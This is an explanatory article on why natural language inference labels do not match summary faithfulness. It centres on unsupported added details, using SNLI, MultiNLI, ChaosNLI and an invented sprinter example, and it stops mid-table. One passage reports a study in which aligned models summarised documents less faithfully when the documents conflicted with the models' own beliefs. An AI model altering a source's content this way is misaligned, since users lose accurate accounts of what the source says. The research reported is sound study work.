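# Why entailment labels do not coincide with faithfulness: the case of unsupported added details

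## What entailment labels and faithfulness labels record

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one short text follows from another. From 2015 onwards, researchers built very large collections of labelled sentence pairs for this task. Others soon used those labels, and the models trained on them, to check whether a machine-written text, usually a summary, is faithful to its source document. Both tasks involve judging one text against another, but their labels can differ when a summary adds a small detail, such as a nationality that is not in the document.

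### The inference task and its instructions

In an NLI problem, the reader takes a premise as given and judges a hypothesis against it. The label "entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that the two conflict, and "neutral" means neither. The textbook standard for "entailment" is strict, requiring the hypothesis to be true in every situation where the premise is true. The textual-entailment competitions of the 2000s used a looser standard, which required only that the hypothesis be most likely true. People produce the labels in a dataset, so what the labels record depends on what the dataset's makers asked those people to do.

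*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs of premises and hypotheses. The premises were photo captions from an existing collection. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, one that was definitely a true description of the photo (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Workers were to use "only the caption and what you know about the world".

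The instructions included examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The definitely true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", and the definitely false one had the pets sitting on a couch. The alternative that might be true was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The dogs' young age and the stick are not in the original caption, so the example for the neutral label contained added details.

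For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements under similar instructions. A label became the "gold label" if at least three of the five people, including the writer, had chosen it. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, and 58% were unanimous. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. One validated pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The other nine tenths of the pairs have only the writer's label, which records what the writer was trying to produce and which nobody else checked.

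The second large corpus, MultiNLI, used the same method on harder text. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. For each line of text, writers wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in it, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". They too were told to use their knowledge of the world. In a typical neutral pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which adds a motive the speaker never gave.

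Williams and colleagues define entailment more strictly in their description of the corpus than in their prompt. The description says that an entailed hypothesis is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", but the people who wrote hypotheses for non-fiction lines worked from the phrase "definitely correct" and their own knowledge. Some of that knowledge is harmless, because nobody can infer that a dog is an animal without knowing what a dog is. Other knowledge adds facts that the premise does not contain. A person who reads that a meeting took place in Lyon and writes that it took place in France is definitely correct, but has relied on knowing that Lyon is in France. Neither prompt separated knowledge of the language from external knowledge, meaning facts about the world that are not in the text.

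### The same-situation assumption

Annotators must decide whether two sentences are about the same thing before they can label the pair. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if both describe one sinking, but the right label is neutral if there may have been two boats. Entailment also depends on this decision. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

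Both policies cause problems. Without the assumption that two sentences describe the same event, few sentences contradict each other apart from sweeping general statements. If that assumption is always made, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both. SNLI addressed this by having both captions describe a single photo from the same point of view, so a worker who read "A dog is lying in the grass" could take any dog in the new caption to be that dog. Bowman and colleagues say this reduces the problem but does not fully solve it. MultiNLI has no photos, and its writers used the "situation or event in the line" as the shared reference instead.

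Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call this the reference determinacy assumption, or more plainly, the "same-situation assumption". In one SNLI pair they cite, one sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction. Without the assumption the label would probably be neutral, since both sentences could be true of different situations. Chen and colleagues also examined 500 pairs from each corpus, drawn from a collection in which 100 people had relabelled every pair. They found an ambiguous reference in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs, so the assumption could matter for many labels.

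The assumption is usually fair for a summary and its source, because a summary is supposed to be about the people and events in the document. But it establishes only whom a sentence is about, not whether the document supports everything the sentence adds about that person.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A generated text is faithful if its source supports every factual statement in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) likewise say that a summary contains a hallucination if any span of it lacks support in the document, however good the rest of the summary is. Paraphrases and information that a reader can infer from the document are not hallucinations.

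Recent instructions for faithfulness checking explicitly forbid outside knowledge. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to check responses using only the document, "never outside knowledge", and to fail any response with a single invented, altered or unverifiable detail, even if the rest is correct. Omissions are not penalized. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a similar prompt for single summary sentences, but adds that the judge should label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. SNLI workers, by contrast, were allowed to use their knowledge of the world, and their instructions did not address unverifiable details beyond the example of the puppies.

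Factuality, by contrast, is truth about the world, whether or not the source supports the statement. Many papers use "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness. For example, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines a factually consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails. It separates this from fact checking, which tests a statement against all available knowledge. A factually consistent summary can still be false, because the source itself may be wrong.

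Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *HalluLens* how an answer can be true but unfaithful. In their example, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a model that is asked where the games were held according to the document answers Paris. Human annotation can work by the same rule. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which people marked unsupported spans. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that, under RAGTruth's criterion, a correct statement can still count as hallucinated if the supplied context does not support it.

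Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, give a more practical example than Mars. Software that extracts information from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported, even where they conflict with medical knowledge. They also measured how well current models meet this standard. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in a central claim, which agreed with a model's beliefs in one document and conflicted with them in the other, and asked models for summaries. Every aligned model (one trained further to be helpful and to avoid harm) was less faithful to the conflicting documents. Under a direct request for a summary, the difference ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

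### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Unfaithful content either conflicts with the source (an intrinsic error) or adds something the source does not contain (an extrinsic error). The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) draws this distinction and notes that extrinsic content is often accurate.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted, which matters to anyone comparing papers. Maynez and colleagues, who brought the terms into summarisation research, applied them according to where the material came from. One of their source articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summarisation system turned this into "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the system took its words from the article and joined them wrongly. Another system wrote that the election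 was in 2016. The article gives no year, so the date is extrinsic, although it is correct. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, and a journalist's summary has "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues call this intrinsic, though it is true and conflicts with nothing in the article. It would be extrinsic if the test were conflict with the article.

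Bang and colleagues have since redefined the terms again, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, which includes content the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Agnimo and colleagues use the same definitions. A nationality missing from the source is therefore an extrinsic error in most of the summarisation literature but an intrinsic one in some papers from 2025 and 2026. The older distinction is more useful for added details because it separates a nationality that contradicts the source from one the source does not mention.

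Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in 2020, but they were willing to accept hallucinations that improved a summary, provided the result was factual given the document and the associated background knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that such additions could improve a summary. This dispute is about what a good summary should contain and does not change the definition of faithfulness. The correct "2016" is still unfaithful to an article that gives no year, even if the reader is glad to have it.

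### Why inference models came to check summaries

If a faithful summary says only what its source supports, then each of its sentences should follow from the source, and NLI models are trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) started from this idea, treating the source as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis. NLI also had the practical advantage of existing training data. SNLI and MultiNLI together offered about a million pairs, whereas Kryściński and colleagues knew of no human-labelled training set for factual consistency in 2019 and thought a large one too expensive to make.

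The labels also seem to correspond. *NLI to the Rescue*, by Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, maps contradiction to intrinsic hallucination, neutral to extrinsic hallucination and entailment to no hallucination. A check that only passes or fails a summary puts contradiction and neutral in the same category. Falke and colleagues note in a footnote that information absent from the document would be neutral in NLI terms but is still undesired in a summary. They avoided the word "entailment" with their crowdworkers, who might not know it, and asked instead whether each summary sentence was "correct given the information in the article".

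The first tests of NLI models for checking faithfulness, including Falke's, had poor results, but the method is still used. *HalluScan* (2026) splits a model's response into atomic claims (single small statements) and pairs each with the most relevant passage of evidence. A model fine-tuned on MultiNLI then estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. Treating entailment as faithfulness is valid only if an "entailment" label means that nothing in the hypothesis goes beyond the premise.

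### An invented example

A simple invented example shows how entailment and faithfulness labels can differ. The source reads "The sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres on Saturday", and the summary reads "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres". Four variants of this example change either the facts or what else the source contains.

| Variant | What the source gives about his nationality | The truth |
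|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | He is Belgian |
| B | Nothing | He is not Belgian |
| C | Another nationality: it calls him "the French sprinter" | Left open |
| D | No direct statement, but a strong clue: he runs for the Belgian team | Left open |

The summary also drops "on Saturday". That is an omission, and it does no harm to entailment or to faithfulness.

Variants A and B are neutral under strict entailment because the source would be just as true if the winner came from Belgium, France or Canada. The two variants consist of the same pair of sentences, so an annotator who has only the texts cannot tell them apart. An annotator who looks Dupont up and finds a Belgian passport learns about the factuality of the summary, but the source still contains no information about where the winner came from.

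## Where the two definitions give different verdicts

### One sentence, several claims

The summary in the invented example, "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres", contains three claims: that Dupont won the race, that he is a sprinter and that he is Belgian. The summary is true only if all three claims are, because a Belgian sprinter is someone who is both Belgian and a sprinter. Adjectives such as "former" and "alleged" work differently, since a former sprinter is no longer a sprinter and an alleged thief may not be a thief.

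Under strict entailment, such a sentence counts as a conjunction. A source entails "P and Q" exactly when it entails both P and Q. If the source could be true while Q is false, it does not entail the conjunction, however firmly it establishes P. In variants A and B, the source could be true even if Dupont were Canadian, so it entails two of the three claims but not the whole sentence.

Faithfulness also requires support for every factual statement. Neither definition makes an exception for details mentioned in passing, such as Dupont's nationality in a sentence about the race. Linguists would say that "Belgian" is not part of the sentence's at-issue content, which is its main point. But someone who reads the summary will still believe that Dupont is Belgian, and may well repeat it.

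A single label for the whole sentence also doesn't show which claim the source fails to support. "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres" and "Marc Dupont grew up on a farm" are both neutral against this source, although deleting "Belgian" would fix the first and nothing in the source supports the second. A contradiction can hide an unsupported claim in the same sentence. If the source calls Dupont French and omits his age, "the 19-year-old Belgian sprinter" gets his nationality wrong and adds an unsupported age, but the sentence is labelled only "contradiction". Labelling each atomic claim separately avoids both problems.

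### The "most likely true" definition

Research on textual entailment began with a looser standard. In 2005, the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge invited teams to build systems that decide whether one snippet of news text follows from another. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) wrote in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The reader may use common background knowledge. They knew that formal semantics uses strict entailment, but thought that practical applications such as question answering also needed less certain inferences.

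The entailment definition lets annotators accept hypotheses that the text does not strictly imply. One text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and annotators accepted the hypothesis that its national language is Arabic. Another reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal. Annotators accepted that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have been wounded in the shooting and died months later. A third text reports the government's claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and annotators accepted a hypothesis that states this as fact. A faithfulness checker would have good reason to reject a summary that made the same change, because it would present a reported claim as an established one.

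Under the challenge's guidelines, a hypothesis was false if any part of it could not be inferred from the text, which is the conjunction rule. But an inference that was very probable but not certain still counted as true, so some added details were acceptable. Annotators could rely on common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not on specific facts, such as what Yahoo paid to buy Overture. The guidelines did not quantify "very probable" or define the limits of common knowledge.

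The organisers dealt with the difficult cases mostly by removing them. They told annotators to avoid vague examples and discarded the roughly 20% of pairs on which two judges disagreed. One organiser then cut a further 13% that looked controversial. Such a filter tends to remove examples like a nationality that a name merely suggests, so the finished dataset is little help in judging them.

In its later guidelines, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the US standards agency NIST stated a limit on background knowledge. The text and the reader's knowledge together must entail the hypothesis, but the knowledge alone must not. A sentence about shrinking permafrost therefore entails that ice is melting in the Arctic, given what readers know about permafrost. A sentence that only calls "the problem" man-made does not entail that ice is melting in the Antarctic, even if the problem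 is melting ice, because the sentence adds no support for that conclusion.

This limit, that common knowledge alone must not establish the hypothesis, excludes an added nationality only if someone first splits the sentence into separate claims. Suppose a source reports Usain Bolt's victory without mentioning Jamaica, and the hypothesis is "The Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt won the 100 metres". The source and the common knowledge that Bolt is Jamaican together entail the whole sentence. It passes because common knowledge alone does not establish that he won this race. The claim "Usain Bolt is Jamaican", tested on its own, fails because a reader can accept it without looking at the source.

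### Zaenen, Manning and the reply

In 2005, almost immediately after the definition appeared, the linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that it was too imprecise. They wanted to limit how much world knowledge could be used in an inference and to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a writer suggests without stating. Some implicatures come from particular words, such as "but", which suggests a contrast. Others come from what readers expect of a cooperative writer. For example, "most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, because otherwise the writer would have written "all".

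Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist, took the opposite side in 2006. He argued that annotation should feel natural to untrained people, and that language technology should model the inferences people actually draw rather than those experts prescribe. One of his examples is a sentence about a Nokia manager, Jorma Ollila, "taking the helm in 1992". Someone looking for Nokia's chief executives would want a system to find Ollila there, although the sentence does not contain his title. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* that a dataset can mark which inferences depend on world knowledge and still include them.

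Manning's case is strong for a search engine, because a user who gets the Ollila sentence can read it and decide whether it answers the question. The reader of a summary often has only the summary and cannot tell which parts came from the document and which from background knowledge. A faithfulness checker therefore has to make the distinction that Zaenen and her colleagues asked for.

The large datasets nevertheless followed the commonsense approach. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) attributes the approach's wide adoption, in SNLI and MultiNLI among others, largely to the ease with which untrained annotators can use it. Ease of use is a good reason to choose an approach when a dataset needs half a million labels, but it has no bearing on whether the labels are suitable for checking summaries.

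Some recent work has brought the distinction back. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) divides entailment into explicit entailment, which follows from the words and grammar, and implied entailment, which also depends on something further, such as world knowledge or an implicature. It puts the share of implied entailments at about 9% in SNLI and 4% in MultiNLI. *LiTEx* (2025) similarly divides the explanations people give for their labels into those that rely only on the two texts and those that use outside knowledge. A label with such an explanation would show where "Belgian" came from, but the entailment labels in SNLI and MultiNLI do not.

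### A nationality that is 90% likely

Suppose that nine out of ten sprinters named Marc Dupont are Belgian, and that the source gives the sprinter's name but not his nationality. The verdict on the summary then depends on which of the three standards we apply.

Under the "most likely true" definition, an annotator can label the summary as entailed, because a reader who knows about the name would infer that Dupont is probably Belgian. A cautious annotator might refuse, since the 2005 guidelines required the probability to be clearly very high, but the definition allows the label. Strict entailment rules the summary out, because in one case out of ten the source is true and the summary is false, and it would still do so if the probability were 99%. The summary is also unfaithful, because the source contains Dupont's name but no passage about Dupont's nationality, which has to be inferred from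 a statistic about names.

The name in the source is evidence, but there is a good argument that high probability is not enough even for textual entailment. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) imagine that John enters a raffle with a million tickets. He most probably lost, but "John entered a million-ticket raffle" does not entail "John lost the raffle", because the first sentence leaves open who won. They therefore drop the reference to probability and propose that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probably true.

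The raffle also helps explain why the cardinal's death in 1993 seems acceptable and Dupont's nationality does not. Neither inference is certain, but the report of the shootout describes the event that killed the cardinal and gives its date, while the report of the race describes nothing that bears on where Dupont comes from. His nationality is inferred from probability, as John's loss is, although John's loss is far more probable.

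Another problem with the looser definition is that it can accept every detail in a sentence but reject the sentence as a whole. If a summary sentence adds seven independent details, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all seven are true is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so the sentence is not most likely true even though each detail is. This cannot happen under strict entailment, because a source that entails every part of a sentence also entails the whole. Splitting a text into atomic claims therefore shows where a sentence fails under strict entailment, but it can miss the failure under the "most likely true" standard, because every claim may pass.

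### Four kinds of mismatch

Under strict entailment, variants A and B are **neutral and unfaithful**. These verdicts are compatible, but only "unfaithful" marks the detail as a fault. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, distinguish a "true neutral", where an annotator has no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction, from a "conflicting neutral", where there are strong reasons for both. Dupont's unsupported nationality is a true neutral, and an editor can fix it by deleting a word. A conflicting neutral may mean that the sentence is ambiguous, in which case the editor has to find out which reading the writer intended.

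**Labelled as entailment yet unsupported.** The annotator accepts a detail that the source does not contain. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives an example from MultiNLI. The premise states that 58% of the beds at the hospital company Columbia/HCA are empty, and the hypothesis is "58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet almost every annotator chose entailment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people tend to ignore or accommodate an addition that carries little information, especially in a modifier or parenthesis. "Belgian" is a one-word modifier, so annotators can also label variants A and B as entailment. They can do the same in the 90% case, but possibly for a different reason. An annotator who accommodates "Belgian" accepts it without evidence, while one who relies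 on the name may be applying the looser definition correctly.

Readers can accept a text as faithful even when its source does not entail it, partly because strict entailment allows less change in wording than most readers do. Nighojkar and colleagues discuss the pair "The woman is cutting a tomato" and "The woman is slicing a tomato", which other researchers had called neutral under a "strict interpretation" because she could be cutting squares. They complain that nobody had defined "strict" precisely. Few readers would call a summary unfaithful for writing "slicing" where the source says "cutting". Many would also accept "some of the passengers died" as a summary of "most of the passengers survived", though the original would still be true if everyone had lived. A chatbot's "Happy to help!" does not follow from any document, but it makes no factual claim that needs support.

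Some hypotheses are entailed only with external knowledge. In one of NIST's examples, the text says that the edge of a glacier in Alaska is receding, and the hypothesis is that ice is melting in the Arctic. A reader needs to know that Alaska is in the Arctic and that glaciers recede because they melt. Korman and colleagues point out that "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" gives New Zealanders good reason to infer that he is from New Zealand, while most other people have never heard of Tauranga. They conclude that whether a text entails a hypothesis depends on the group of readers. A faithfulness rule that forbids all outside knowledge would reject the inference for everyone. Some annotation schemes have a separate label for such cases.

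Variant D, in which Dupont runs for the Belgian team, falls into this last group if national teams admit only citizens. The source states that he runs for the team, and a general rule about teams connects that fact to his nationality. Looking up his passport would instead add a new fact about Dupont himself. If the rule has exceptions, the inference is only probable, but a reader may still accept it, and D then belongs with the tomato example.

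In variant C, the source calls Dupont French and the summary calls him Belgian. Strictly speaking, this is neutral, because he could hold both nationalities, though most people would read it as a contradiction. Either way, the source does not support "Belgian".

| Variant | Strict entailment | "Most likely true" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no nationality given, he is Belgian | Neutral | Entailed if his name makes it likely enough | Unfaithful |
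| B: no nationality given, he is not Belgian | Neutral | Same as A, because the texts are the same | Unfaithful |
| C: the source calls him French | Neutral if he could hold both nationalities, otherwise contradiction | Not entailed | Unfaithful |
| D: he runs for the Belgian team | Neutral, unless an eligibility rule is added | Entailed | Depends on whether the checker allows the inference |

### Counting everything except entailment as unfaithful

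The obvious fix is to treat "entailment" as faithful and the other two labels as unfaithful. Badathala and colleagues do this when they need to label text only as hallucinated or not.

If the labels record strict entailment, the repair works well on added details. It rejects A, B and C, and nobody has to decide whether a Frenchman can also be Belgian, because neutral and contradictory sentences are both rejected. By the conjunction rule, a sentence that passes cannot state a nationality that the source leaves open.

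The exceptions are mostly logical oddities, where a source strictly entails a statement but a sensible checker would not accept that the source supports it. Any source strictly entails a statement that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not". An inconsistent source strictly entails everything, because the whole source cannot be true in any situation. Korman and colleagues describe a witness who testifies to being both at a friend's house and at the gym at 7:30 pm on the same day. Under the strict definition, that testimony also entails that Marc Dupont is Belgian. They also note that a set of axioms strictly entails every theorem that follows from it, including those whose proofs no ordinary reader could find.

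The larger problem with the strict version is false alarms. It rejects the sliced tomato, the passengers who died, Tauranga in New Zealand and the chatbot's "Happy to help!". It also rejects D unless someone adds the eligibility rule to the source.

Relaxing the standard to "most likely true" makes most of these acceptable again, but it can also admit the nationality that is 90% likely. Raising the required probability does not solve the problem. When a report says that most passengers survived, readers tend to accept that some died, but they tend to reject the statement that John lost the raffle, even though it is almost certain and probably the more likely of the two. Readers judge a conclusion by how the text supports it, which a probability does not measure.

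The repair has a more basic weakness with the labels in real datasets, because it affects only sentences that annotators did not label as entailment. If an annotator accommodated "Belgian" and chose "entailment", the summary counts as faithful no matter how strictly the checker treats the other two labels.

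## How people label a hypothesis with an added detail

SNLI and MultiNLI give at most five labels for each checked pair, too few to tell whether one in ten annotators or four in ten would accept an added detail like "Belgian". Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) therefore collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs to create ChaosNLI, which they describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to study disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, uses both the SNLI and MultiNLI parts.

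The workers decided whether each hypothesis was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and were to pick the best-seeming category if unsure. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs. Nie and colleagues later blocked a further 14% or so of workers for poor results, and kept checking the rest with pairs whose answer was already clear. The labels therefore come from people who understood the task, although they worked fast, with a median time of 13.3 seconds per MultiNLI pair.

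When 100 new annotators labeled each pair, the most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another pair, a person is gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis adds that the person is falling "to safety". Of the new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

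### Ten sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe tried to explain such splits. They drew 450 MultiNLI pairs at random from ChaosNLI and added 60 more on which no three of the five original annotators had agreed. One annotator read 400 of the ChaosNLI pairs and developed categories for the reasons people disagreed. A second annotator learned the categories, and both applied them to the remaining 110 pairs, sometimes giving a pair more than one. The two annotators, who both had graduate training in linguistics, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

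The final list has ten categories. The first five in the table concern unclear meaning, the next three gaps in the guidelines, and the last two annotators' habits.

| Category | What divides annotators | Pairs | Share with at least 80 matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word is vague or has several senses | 124 | 17.7% |
| Implicature | The premise suggests something without stating it | 24 | 12.5% |
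| Presupposition | The hypothesis concerns something the premise takes for granted | 12 | 0% |
| Probabilistic enrichment | An inference is likely but not certain | 165 | 13.3% |
| Imperfection | A sentence is garbled or incomplete | 22 | 22.7% |
| Coreference | The sentences may be about different people or events | 75 | 14.7% |
| Temporal reference | The answer depends on the time in question | 12 | 25.0% |
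| Interrogative hypothesis | The hypothesis is a question | 15 | 20.0% |
| Accommodating minimally added content | The hypothesis adds a little to what the premise entails | 51 | 25.5% |
| High overlap | The sentences share most of their words | 8 | 0% |

Added details appear in at least two of these categories. In one example of probabilistic enrichment, the speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it absurd, and 63 of 100 people chose entailment. The nod is some evidence of his opinion, much as Dupont's name is some evidence of his nationality. Every pair in the accommodation category has an added detail. The same-situation assumption causes disagreement in the coreference category.

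Accommodation has the highest share of pairs with at least 80 matching labels, 13 out of 51. A pair also counts if 80 people agreed on neutral, so annotators did not necessarily accept the addition in all 13.

### Three additions and their votes

Three of the accommodation pairs show how widely the votes can vary.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
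| 58% of Columbia/HCA's hospital beds are empty | The same, with "said the report" at the end | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| "And here, current history adds a major point" | "Current American history adds a major point" | 32 | 67 | 1 |
| Windsurfers can hire equipment on beaches at Tel Aviv and four other places | Equipment is available for hire in Tel Aviv "all year round" | 7 | 93 | 0 |

None of the three premises supports the added detail, so all three pairs are neutral under strict entailment and all three hypotheses would be unfaithful as summaries. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that "said the report" would make a generated summary inaccurate if the source mentioned no report. In a second pair with an invented attribution, the premise says that the key question may be when Hillary knew something, and the hypothesis adds "according to current reports". For this pair, 90 people chose entailment, almost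 as many as for "said the report".

"American" is the closest of the three to "Belgian", since both are one-word modifiers that assign something to a country. About a third of annotators accepted "American". This result comes from one sentence, and the share might be much higher or lower for another nationality in another sentence.

Jiang and de Marneffe explain the differences by at-issue content. On their account, the further a detail is from the sentence's main point, the more easily annotators ignore it. "Said the report" is a parenthetical at the end of its sentence, far from the main point. "American" modifies the subject and is somewhat closer. "All year round" modifies the whole clause, so a reader judging whether equipment is available has to consider when it is available.

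Jiang and de Marneffe write that the difference "could be due to" grammatical position, but they did not test this. The three additions also differ in other ways. Year-round hire is a substantial claim about a seaside business, while an unnamed report changes little. Some annotators may have thought "American" a good guess because MultiNLI's premises are in American English. A proper test would keep the detail and change only its position. For example, "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres" and "Marc Dupont, who won the 100 metres, is Belgian" make the same claims about the winner, but only the second makes his nationality the main point. If annotators accepted the first more often than the second, given the same source, position would be the likely reason.

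An earlier experiment instead kept the position fixed and varied the detail. In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch inserted one adjective before a noun in sentences from news, photo captions, online debates and fiction. For each pair of sentences, three people rated how likely the longer one was to be true if the original was, on a scale from definite contradiction to definite entailment. About 15% of the pairs in the resulting benchmark counted as entailments.

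The adjectives that annotators accepted were often typical of the noun, as in "sandy beach" or "little baby", or stressed its importance, as in "huge problem". But when the experimenters inserted "Japanese" before "economy" in a sentence about President Bush travelling to Michigan to speak about the economy, annotators called the result a contradiction, because they could see no reason for him to go to Michigan to discuss Japan. All of these adjectives stand directly before a noun, so position cannot fully explain the labels, which also depend on what annotators already expect.

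Some of the inserted adjectives had real support, so the 15% is not a rate of accommodation. One sentence reports an attack that killed at least 12 civilians, which already implies that the attack was "deadly". Pavlick and Callison-Burch also found in a pilot study that people accepted an adjective more often when it had been in the original sentence. The other words in such sentences tended to convey the same information. For instance, "investor confidence" makes it clear that "the system" is the financial system.

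### The reasons annotators give

Votes alone do not show whether an annotator overlooked a detail, noticed it and thought it harmless, or judged it probably true. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 native speakers of English to explain their own labels, and collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 MultiNLI pairs. Annotators judged whether a statement was "most likely to be true", which is a looser question than the one in ChaosNLI.

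Some of the explanations fit the at-issue account. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing for air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of his stance. One annotator chose entailment and explained only why the following was large. Another chose neutral because pundits might follow him for other reasons. The two annotators took different parts of the hypothesis as its main point.

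People can notice an added detail and accept it because they think it is probable. In another pair, the premise is that democracies are unlikely to go to war unless they are attacked, and the hypothesis adds "on their soil". One annotator judged the statement true, reasoning that an attack on a country most probably happens on its soil. Another objected that the context gave no location for the attack.

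Such explanations also cast doubt on the original categories. When one of the researchers reclassified the pairs using the annotators' own reasons, agreement with the earlier classification was only 0.30. Jiang and colleagues replaced "accommodating minimally added content" and "high overlap" with a broader category, which covers pairs where annotators take a sentence to answer different questions and applied to 28 of the 122 pairs. So "accommodation" usefully names a pattern in the votes, but nobody has established that it is a single habit with a single cause.

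Many annotators do object to added details. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the explanations in this collection and a similar one into eight categories, and "absence of mention" is the largest category in both.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also shows that people take back some of their entailment labels. Four annotators labeled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons without knowing who had written them. Initially, 263 pairs had at least one entailment label. That number fell to 210 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed labels whose reasons were no longer accepted by the annotators who wrote them, and to 177 when they instead required approval from at least two of the other three annotators. For neutral, the numbers were 403, 380 and 335, a much smaller proportional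 fall.

In one pair that lost its entailment label, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. All four annotators, including the one who had chosen entailment, rejected the reason given for that label. A second round of judgments therefore removes some entailment labels given to hypotheses with unsupported details. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did not count added details separately, so their figures do not show how many of the withdrawn labels involved one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since used the two rounds to separate the difficulty of a pair from lasting differences between annotators.

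### What a vote of five records

For the pairs that several people checked, most users of SNLI and MultiNLI see only the gold label, and a majority vote can turn a minority habit into an official answer. Suppose that each of five annotators independently chooses entailment with probability p. The probability that at least three of them do so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For the "American" pair, p is 0.32. The three terms are about 0.152, 0.036 and 0.003, which add up to 0.19. If researchers repeatedly gave the pair to five new people, the majority label would be entailment about 19% of the time and neutral about 80% of the time. In the remaining 1% or so, no label would win three votes. When a label did win, the dataset would record only that label, without showing that about a third of annotators disagree with it if it is neutral, or about two thirds if it is entailment.

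The same formula gives the other two pairs in the table below. The last column shows how often exactly three of the five labels would match.

| Addition | Share choosing entailment | Majority for entailment | Exactly three of five labels match |
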